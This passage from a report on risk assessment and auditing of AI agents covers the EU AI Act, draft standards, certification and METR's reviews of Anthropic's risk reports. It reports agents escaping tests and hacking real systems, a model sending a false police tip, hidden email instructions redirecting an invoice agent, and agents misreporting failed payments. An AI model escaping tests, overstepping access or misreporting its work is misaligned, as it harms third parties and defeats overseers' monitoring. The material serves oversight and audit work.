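Inquiries examine the assessments of systems that crashed. If 80% of all safety cases were careless, and carelessness had no effect on the risk of an accident, investigators would still find a careless safety case in about 80% of accidents. Measuring how much a bad assessment adds to the risk would also require a sample of safety cases for aircraft that never crashed, which neither inquiry was meant to examine.

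ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors is less affected by this problem because it draws on the regulator's routine reviews. Its list of common faults includes unrealistically low frequencies for unlikely events, as with the Nimrod's fuel leaks, and unsupported assumptions that later sections treat as fact, much as Boeing treated the three seconds. These faults are evidently common in safety cases that no accident has drawn attention to, so they are worth looking for, but finding one doesn't show that an accident is likely.

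Investigators also know which hazard led to the accident. Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful safety case would have prevented the Nimrod accident may well be right, since the hazard, H73, was on the list and the crews knew how they used the duct. But anyone who reads the safety case now will look at H73 first. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, H73 was one of many open hazards, and a reader would have needed some other reason to pick it out.

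Aircraft also change far more slowly than AI agents. The Nimrod's design flaws accumulated over 20 years, and its safety case took almost four to write. A supplier may replace the model behind the invoice agent several times in one year, so an assessment that took four years would be out of date long before anyone signed it. Boeing itself changed MCAS and could have reopened its own analysis, whereas the invoice company may not know that its model has changed.

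An agent's failure is easier to investigate than an aircraft crash in one respect, because investigators can rerun the agent. Fighting in the area cut short the examination of the Nimrod crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and investigators could not repeat XV230's flight with a different duct. The invoice company can restart its agent from the log just before a wrong payment, change one thing at a time and see whether the agent still makes the payment. It can do this only if it has kept the log and can still run the model version that made the mistake.

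## What laws and regulators ask to see

No general AI law requires a company to do an FMEA. The EU's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to identify risks, reduce them, test the result and keep records, and a failure-mode assessment can supply much of this material. Some industry-specific rules name FMEA as an acceptable method. The evidence a company must show therefore depends on what its agent does and where it operates.

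### Which agents the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and has no separate category for agents. A system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU product law covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it before sale, according to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions. A stand-alone system is high-risk if Annex III lists its purpose. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

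| The agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays supplier invoices | No | Annex III does not list paying bills |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Decides whether a person gets a loan | Yes | Annex III lists the credit assessment of individuals |
| Looks for fraudulent payments | No | The entry on credit makes an exception for detecting fraud |
| Keeps a power grid within safe limits | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
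| Writes and runs software | Usually not | It becomes high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed purpose |

An agent's autonomy and the money it controls don't affect whether it is classed as high-risk. A simple program that ranks CVs is high-risk, while an agent that looks for security holes, like the one that attacked a real software project in July 2026, usually is not. A provider can also treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons before release, and authorities can request them.

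The Act therefore requires little for the invoice agent, and the worksheet is voluntary. The company has to help its staff learn about AI. If the agent writes to suppliers, its provider has to make sure the suppliers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

This would change if the company also had the agent rate freelancers and decide who gets the next job. Annex III classes such decisions about workers as high-risk, so the company would legally become the agent's provider, with all a provider's duties. It would then need information that only the original provider has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to hand over documentation, allow technical access for testing, and inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the Act's most direct requirement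 to list failures. The requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a provider can probably avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms.

The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model or tools, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs in order to comply. Barrett and colleagues found that customers of the most advanced models get no safety case from the developer to build on. For high-risk systems, this agreement could at least secure a list of known failures and notice of new versions. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ordinary invoice company has no right to such an agreement and would have to negotiate for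 the information.

### The new dates

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It also exempted machinery from the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

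A high-risk system placed on the market before the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provider can keep selling new units of the old design. An agent could lose this exemption quickly, because suppliers replace models several times a year. The regulation does not list which changes are significant, so it is unclear whether a new model alone would count.

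### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text that includes the July amendments, lists four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use. It estimates and evaluates the risks of normal use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It evaluates any further risks that emerge from data collected after release. It adopts measures against the risks it has identified.

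An FMEA worksheet fits these steps fairly well, but the invoice team scored severity mainly by what a failure would cost the company, whereas Article 9 of the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that rates freelancers, a rating that unfairly excludes somebody from work would matter under Article 9, but a €5,000 theft from the company might not. The team would need a second severity scale based on harm to the people affected. The missing wages, which the original worksheet omitted, would probably rank higher on that scale than any of its four rows.

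The article limits the analysis to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider's file might therefore omit risks that only the deployer can control. The worksheet should still include them, because the deployer needs to know about them.

One paragraph of Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires measures against the risks of normal use and does not mention misuse. But a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks it has evaluated, including misuse, "in as far as technically feasible" through design. Controls for the remaining risks come next, followed by information and training for deployers. This seems stricter than the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable". Lawyers are still working out how much reduction is enough. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* offers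 conceptual tests for this, and Schuett, in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpreted an earlier draft of Article 9 partly to help the people writing the standards.

The provider must also judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The whole-system requirement matters to FMEA users because the worksheet scores each row separately. Article 9 does not set an acceptable level or name the person who must make the judgement.

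Tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance, so the provider cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. However, the article does not specify a threshold or confidence level. A provider that promised at most one wrong rating in 1,000 could therefore report 1,000 runs without an error as a pass, although by the rule of three it would need about 3,000 to support that claim with 95% confidence.

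### Who reads the documents, and when

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that member states have approved to assess products) judge whether the system complies. The minimum contents in the Commission's *Annex IV* include the system's version, "foreseeable unintended outcomes", signed and dated test reports, a detailed description of the risk management system, and a record of changes. An FMEA would help most with the unintended outcomes. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

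Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures that cover risk management, testing, monitoring, incident reports and the division of responsibility. A small company can have simpler procedures than a large one, but the European Union still requires enough rigour for the company's AI system to comply.

Article 43 determines who checks compliance. For most purposes in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so nobody outside the company has to read the risk file before release. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Systems built into products go through the product's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers assess themselves, they can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover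 all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No harmonised standard for risk management exists yet.

Notified bodies must state which technologies they are competent to assess, using a list of codes in the amended Act. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". A provider whose agent needs an outside assessment can therefore ask whether the notified body holds both codes.

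The first outsider to read a stand-alone agent's failure-mode assessment is likely to be an authority that already suspects a problem. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises most of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as an OpenAI agent that runs on an OpenAI model. The Office can inspect premises, ask staff for explanations, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its records. Authorities can require a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the lower of the two is the limit for small and medium-sized firms. In the AI Office's own cases, a company that refuses to submit to an investigation can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

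### Duties after release

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, based on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to impose a template for this plan, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. In the European Union's view, this lets each provider fit the plan to its own organisation. The change may also make providers' plans harder to compare.

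Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

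The Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware, so a provider that monitors badly gets more time. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, then told the police nine days later. Nine days would have met the Article 73 deadline, had it applied. To object to the 72-day delay, an authority would have to use the monitoring duty in Article 72. The detection column of a worksheet is useful evidence for such an objection, because it records how quickly the provider expected to notice each failure.

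### The draft standard for risk management

Since the Act leaves the method open, much of the practical detail will come from standards. The draft European standard corresponding to Article 9 is CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228. It has no clause or annex devoted to FMEA or STPA, but its clauses follow the order of an engineering risk assessment, and the invoice team could sort its existing work under them.

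| Clause | Subject | What the invoice team has |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Management duties, staff competence, criteria for acceptable risk, the plan and the file | Owners and due dates, but no criteria in the worksheet |
| 5 | How the process fits the system's life cycle | A list of events that reopen the assessment |
| 6 | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations, and estimates of risk | Failure modes, causes, effects, and severity and occurrence scores |
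| 7 | Evaluation of each risk | RPNs and Action Priority, which rank the rows but do not show whether a risk is acceptable |
| 8 | Test plan, testing in real conditions, and reports | A trigger and a definition of failure for each row |
| 9 | Risk controls in order of preference, proof that they work, and residual risk | The bank-details check, its test results and the new scores |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Nothing, because the worksheet has no total |
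| 11 | Review of the risk management | Nothing in the worksheet itself |
| 12 | Collecting information before and after release, and acting on it | The incident log |

The draft's definition of risk doesn't treat detection separately, although a note includes the chance to avoid or limit harm in the probability of harm. A late alarm would therefore lower the risk only if somebody could still get the money back, whereas it would lower an RPN either way. The draft doesn't require a numerical scale for severity, so a team could describe severity in words.

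The standard defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. The drafters adapted an international definition and removed damage to property, which counts only when it can lead to one of these harms. The scope also excludes risks to organisations. Most of the invoice worksheet would fall outside the standard because it concerns the company's money.

The draft separates a hazard from the hazardous situation in which people are exposed to it, and places a risk scenario in the chain that leads to harm. For the version of the agent that rates freelancers, the hazard might be that text in an email can change a rating. In one scenario, a competitor sends a false complaint. The hazardous situation arises when the company assigns work based on the false rating, and the harm is that a qualified person is unfairly excluded. An FMEA row would probably combine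 the middle two steps, "accepts a false complaint" and "uses it to assign work". Separating them suggests adding a safeguard that lets freelancers see and dispute a rating before the company uses it.

A provider could hardly leave attacks like the competitor's email in row A out of the analysis by treating them as only a matter for its security department. The draft's notes on foreseeable misuse cover both deliberate and accidental misuse by everyone who interacts with the system, and its notes on hazards mention cyber threats.

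Acceptability criteria are likely to cause more dispute. The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk, according to the scope in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. One provider could accept one unfair exclusion in 1,000 and another could accept one in 100, and both might conform. The draft has separate processes for the criteria on individual risks and on the overall risk, and an annex on the evidence for the criteria. It also describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider sets its criteria. There is presumably no acceptable rate of violations for rights that EU case law treats as absolute, because the draft defines them as rights that nobody may limit under any circumstances.

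The draft takes its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, and includes the test plan in that file. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the new standard extends the medical approach from physical safety to matters such as discrimination and privacy. The draft also relies on a companion draft about logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Both drafts are from May 2026.

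#### Where the standards stand

prEN 18228 is not yet a standard, and its cover warns that it may change without notice. The draft went out for comment in May 2026. In Germany the public comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards lists publication for 30 March 2027. That would leave providers of stand-alone systems about eight months before their duties begin.

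Because the standards are so late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional, temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends positively. Comments from that stage then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain known faults. The two bodies plan to start work on that next version immediately after the first is published.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal approval stage closed on 11 June 2026 and gives 4 August as the publication date, but still lists the standard as not harmonised. This status matters because once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. Without a citation, the provider has to explain in its documentation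 how it met each requirement.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a way to comply. Its safety and security chapter is closer to a safety case than anything in Article 9.

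A developer that signs this chapter writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. It has to consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each model it sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, though the code doesn't use that term. The code also calls for evaluations by independent outside experts, with some exceptions, and sets deadlines for incident reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

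The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models and impose fines, and signing the code does not exempt a developer from these powers. The European Union notes that codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, do not create a presumption of conformity. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

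The chapter is of limited use to the invoice company because it covers catastrophes caused by the model, not payments to the wrong account. Developers also have to publish only a summary of their reports, and only when publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon have to decide what counts as an inadequate risk assessment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, though this could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

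Both cases concern agents that got out of tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's three break-ins happened after a testing partner mistakenly gave Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the answers on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

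The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. Under the Act, placing something on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in is hard to describe as supplying a product.

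The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing the model as well as from selling it. Officials could then ask whether the developer's assessment had considered that a model under test might reach real systems, and what the developer had done about that risk, without having to treat an escape as a release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have something similar in mind when they mention a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the exemption does not cover this duty, and no court has decided the point.

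If the case goes this way, a developer's old risk assessments would become the main evidence. A company would have to explain why it never listed "the agent reaches a real system from a test", or why it gave that failure a low score, as Boeing had to explain its hazard rating. Both companies have signed the code of practice, so officials can also compare what they did with what they promised. If the Commission finds a breach, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

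### Medical devices, vehicles, Singapore and banks

Other regimes differ most in whether somebody outside the company reads the assessment before release.

| Regime | What the company documents | Who reviews it, and when | If it is deficient | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, tests, changes and a monitoring plan | Usually the provider itself before release, then authorities | Correction, withdrawal, fines | None named |
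| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model | The AI Office, from release | Requests, evaluations, fines | None named |
| US medical devices | Risk management plan, assessment and report | The Food and Drug Administration, before sale for devices that need its permission | Questions or refusal | ISO 14971, which leaves the technique open |
| UN rules on automated lane keeping | Safety concept, hazard analysis and tests | The approval authority or its technical service, before approval | No approval | FMEA, fault trees or STPA given as examples |
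| Singapore's framework for agents | Risks, limits on the agent and named people responsible | The company itself | No penalty under the framework | None named |
| UK banks' models | A list of models and independent validation | Internal validators, with the supervisor able to examine their work | Supervisory action | None named |

ISO 14971 requires more of medical device manufacturers than an FMEA. They must identify hazards in normal as well as fault conditions, which addresses part of Leveson's objection to FMEA. The companion guidance describes FMEA as one technique among several. For each hazard, the risk management file must let a reader trace the analysis, the controls, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard, and its 2023 guidance on software in medical devices recommends submitting the risk management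 plan, assessment and report.

The FDA also has a procedure for authorising changes in advance, which would suit agents. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes the provider has planned in advance. Neither would easily cover an unannounced new model from an outside supplier, because both require the company to describe the change beforehand.

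Vehicle rules come closest to requiring a failure-mode assessment by name. UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires the authority to inspect an analysis that works from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards. It lists FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA as possible methods. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party adopted in draft in January 2026, also requires a safety case. This kind of inspection is easier for cars than it would be for software agents, because authorities have few car models to approve and those models change slowly.

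Singapore's government published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends assessing and limiting an agent's risks before deployment, making named people responsible, adding technical controls and informing users. Its risk factors include access to sensitive data, whether an agent can only read or also make changes, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The invoice team could use these factors to check its severity scores, since the agent does badly on all three. The framework does not reduce a company's existing legal liability.

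Financial supervisors mostly apply rules they wrote for models in general. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected larger banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have people independent of the developers validate them. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has also required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and report major incidents. If a bank ran the invoice agent, its supervisor could ask to see the agent's inventory entry and the validators' report. The validators would use the supplier's worksheet as one input to that report, but they would have to test the agent themselves.

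## What auditors check

A bank's validators test an agent themselves, but many auditors never run the system they report on. "Audit" can mean three different jobs. An audit of the *management system* checks whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them. An audit of *safeguards* checks whether particular safeguards worked as described over a period, such as six months. An audit of the *system* checks whether the agent behaves as its provider claims. A company can pass one and fail another. For example, the invoice company might review and sign its worksheet every quarter, including during months when somebody had switched off the bank-details check.

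| Audit | What the auditor examines | What the worksheet proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Procedures, minutes, training records and a few worksheets | The company looks for failures, scores them and makes somebody responsible for each | Whether it found the important ones |
| Safeguards over a period | Settings, logs and a sample of payments | Which safeguards the company says it has | Whether they ran on every payment |
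| System | The running agent | Which failures the company expects, and how often | Whether the agent fails in those ways, or in others |

The worksheet is direct evidence only in an audit of the management system, because producing it is one of the activities being audited. In other audits, auditors treat it as a list of claims to check.

Many software companies already hire accountants to audit their safeguards and report the results in a format called SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. If a vendor offers only a Type 1 report for its invoice agent, the report is evidence that the safeguards existed on that date, but not that they worked over time.

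### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certifiers

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), and outside bodies certify companies against it. It requires three pieces of work that overlap with a failure-mode assessment. In the *risk assessment*, the company identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and compares them with criteria it has set. The method must be able to give consistent results when repeated, which the two hospital teams would have struggled to show. An auditor could have two people at the invoice company score row A separately and compare the scores.

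In the *risk treatment*, the company chooses safeguards and checks them against an annex of 38 controls. It writes a statement of which controls apply and why it left out the others, and management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The *impact assessment* covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The invoice worksheet would supply much of the risk assessment and treatment but almost nothing for the impact assessment, because it focuses on the company's own losses.

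Auditors normally start by reviewing the documents, then check whether staff follow them. They return every year and repeat the full audit after three years. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to older rules for all certifiers of management systems, which forbid them to certify a system they helped design.

The certificate covers a stated scope, which may be one product or one office, so a customer should check that the scope includes the invoice agent. The certificate does not replace the EU's quality management standard, EN 18286.

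Two other documents often appear in vendors' sales material. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies a general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both are voluntary guidance, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. A vendor that calls itself "NIST compliant" has usually assessed itself or paid a consultant to do so.

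The ISO standards may also fit agents poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate general-purpose models. An auditor who expects a system with one fixed function may not ask what happens when the invoice agent is blocked and chooses its own workaround.

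### A certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, in 2025. The scheme's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. It combines a review of safeguards with outside testing of the agent, including how it resists attacks and uses its tools, repeated at least every three months. This makes it more relevant to rows A and D than a management-system certificate. Quarterly tests would also suit an agent whose model changes several times a year, though a new model could run for almost three months before being tested.

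The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want accurate tests, but the owner of a certification scheme has reason to want many certificates. Claims data should show which incentive is stronger, but the scheme is probably too young to have much. Until then, a buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate, including the number of different cases and the number of failures.

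### Risk to the company and risk to other people

Ziosi and colleagues contrast two definitions of risk used in standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, an opportunity is also a risk, and a company can treat a risk by passing it to somebody else. Ziosi and colleagues exclude transfer and acceptance from their account of risk mitigation because neither reduces harm.

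Suppose an insurance policy refunded the €40,000 a year that the invoice company could lose to criminals without the bank-details check. The company would still pay the premium, but the policy would remove most of its risk. Criminals would still have the money, though, and suppliers would still be waiting to be paid.

The gap is wider if the agent also rates freelancers. Suppose it wrongly rejects 50 qualified people a year, each of whom loses €2,000 of work, and the company fills every job with somebody equally good. The rejected people lose €100,000 a year in total, while the company loses nothing. Someone assessing only the risk to the company's objectives could honestly rate this failure as negligible.

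ISO/IEC 42001 partly closes the gap by requiring companies to do an impact assessment and take the results into account. But the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks whether it followed its own process. A company can therefore be certified after studying the harm to freelancers, writing it down and accepting it. To learn whether the freelancers are safe, a reader needs the impact assessment and the measured rate of wrong rejections.

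### An audit of row A

Suppose an auditor reviews the invoice agent after six months and 60,000 invoices. The auditor should choose which rows to examine, because the company would offer its best ones. Row A is an obvious choice. The company cut its RPN from 189 to 54 because of one safeguard, and the lower score is justified only if that safeguard works.

The auditor first has an engineer show that the safeguard, a check on bank details, is switched on in the live payment software. The auditor then asks for a list of every person and program that can edit the suppliers' account records. If the agent is on the list, or a clerk on it has ever emailed a password to a colleague, the check is not independent of the agent.

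The auditor next asks for the report on the repeated test, because the engineers corrected the check after it released three payments in the first test. If the company never repeated the test, the evidence supports an RPN of 81, regardless of the number on the worksheet. The auditor can also enter a few false account numbers in the copy of the payment system. This takes minutes and would show whether somebody has disabled the check, though so few trials can't measure how often the check fails.

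To test the logs, the auditor should start from the bank statement, because a payment that bypassed the check won't appear in the check's own log. Software can compare all 60,000 payments with the supplier record as it stood on the day of each payment. If the auditor has to work by hand and finds that 300 randomly chosen payments all went through the check, up to 1% of all payments, or 600, could still have bypassed it. Audits of safeguards commonly use samples of 25, and even if all 25 went through the check, up to 11% of payments could have bypassed it.

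Auditors also check whether the log of held payments has too few entries. By the team's own figures, about 120 emails with false bank details arrived in the six months, and the agent tries to pay the false account in 4% of such cases. The log should therefore contain about five holds from fraud, plus others from suppliers that really did change banks. If those figures are right, the chance of no holds from fraud is below 1%, so an empty log probably means that the check was not running or that the estimates were wrong. For each hold, the auditor looks at who released the payment and how quickly, because a clerk who released it within a few seconds did not phone the supplier.

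The auditor then compares versions and dates. Suppose the log shows that the agent's supplier replaced the model at the end of the fourth month, and that the company ran its test before then. The 4% figure is then out of date for the last two months, or 20,000 invoices. The test of the check is still valid if the payment software has not changed.

The auditor interviews the owner last, when there are specific questions to ask, such as who covers for the owner during holidays, what happened to the payment that a clerk released in March without a note, and whether an occurrence score of 2 refers to the agent following a hidden instruction or to money leaving the account. The auditor should also put some of these questions to a clerk in private, because the engineer knows how the check is meant to work but the clerk knows what people do with it on a busy afternoon. The staff at the Nimrod's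 base had the same kind of knowledge about their aircraft.

If everything is in order, the auditor can conclude that, for the dates and versions examined, the check stopped payments to accounts not on the record. This conclusion does not cover a clerk who believes a forged notice and changes the record. An auditor of the management system would probably have stopped much earlier, after confirming that row A had an owner, a date and a completed action.

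### What METR found at Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has published some of the most detailed reviews of an AI developer's risk assessment, in this case Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the equivalent of the invoice company's claim that it found the important failure modes. It gets about two pages, while the claim that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely gets about twelve. Completeness is usually the hardest part of such a case to support, though a short argument can be a good one. The report also lists limitations that would serve as defeaters, for example that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

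Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

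An auditor can thus accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. The reason that persuaded the reviewers will stop applying as models improve. The same could happen with the invoice agent. An auditor might find the worksheet poor but still agree that the agent's losses are tolerable because it can pay only €5,000 at a time. If the company then raised the limit, nothing would support that claim.

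Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their doubts about the monitoring are therefore based on Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

METR's other reviews also separate the conclusion from the support for it. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the adequacy of the report's information and the rigour of its analysis. It found the evidence mostly clear, with some places that needed more analysis. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a section on the risks of AI automating research and development. It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk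 was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The November disagreement resembles a dispute over an occurrence score. Both sides accepted that no disaster was close. But a threshold is supposed to trigger action before a disaster is close, so a company that interprets its own evidence favorably will act late.

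### METR's proposed method

METR argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals rather than each model at its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside each company between 16 February and 16 March. Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, so a review tied to the release date could come after the risk had begun. The invoice company has a similar reason to audit on fixed dates, since its supplier may change the model without announcing a release.

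A June progress report by METR (2026) also includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources, alongside difficult open-ended tasks for the agents and public information about how AI performs in real use. It plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. On the invoice worksheet, a stolen password (row D) would rank high for overreach. A failed payment that the agent reports as made (row C) would rank high for deceptiveness only if the agent knew the payment had failed. An auditor would need the agent's logs to tell a lie from a misreading, and the two call for different safeguards.

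METR's Ajeya Cotra doubts that "auditing" is yet the right word for such work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. This argument applies less to the invoice agent, because "The software holds every payment to an account that is not on the record" is precise enough for an ordinary auditor to disprove. The claim that the team found the important failure modes is closer to the vague claims Cotra criticizes.

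### Access

How much auditors can find depends on what the company lets them see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials. By October 2026 it was giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

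| Level | What the evaluator can do | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | See more information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge that |
| Third (METR) | Work with access like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Readers of an audit should find out which of these levels it resembles. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the first level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. When a review needs such approval, the public can learn very little from the absence of a critical one.

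Good access does not guarantee a useful public report. METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The invoice company's auditor should include a similar table. If the supplier refused to reveal when it changed the model, for instance, the audit report should say so next to row A.

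According to Reuters, METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because a clerk is unlikely to admit in front of a manager that nobody phones the suppliers.

### The hiring audits in New York

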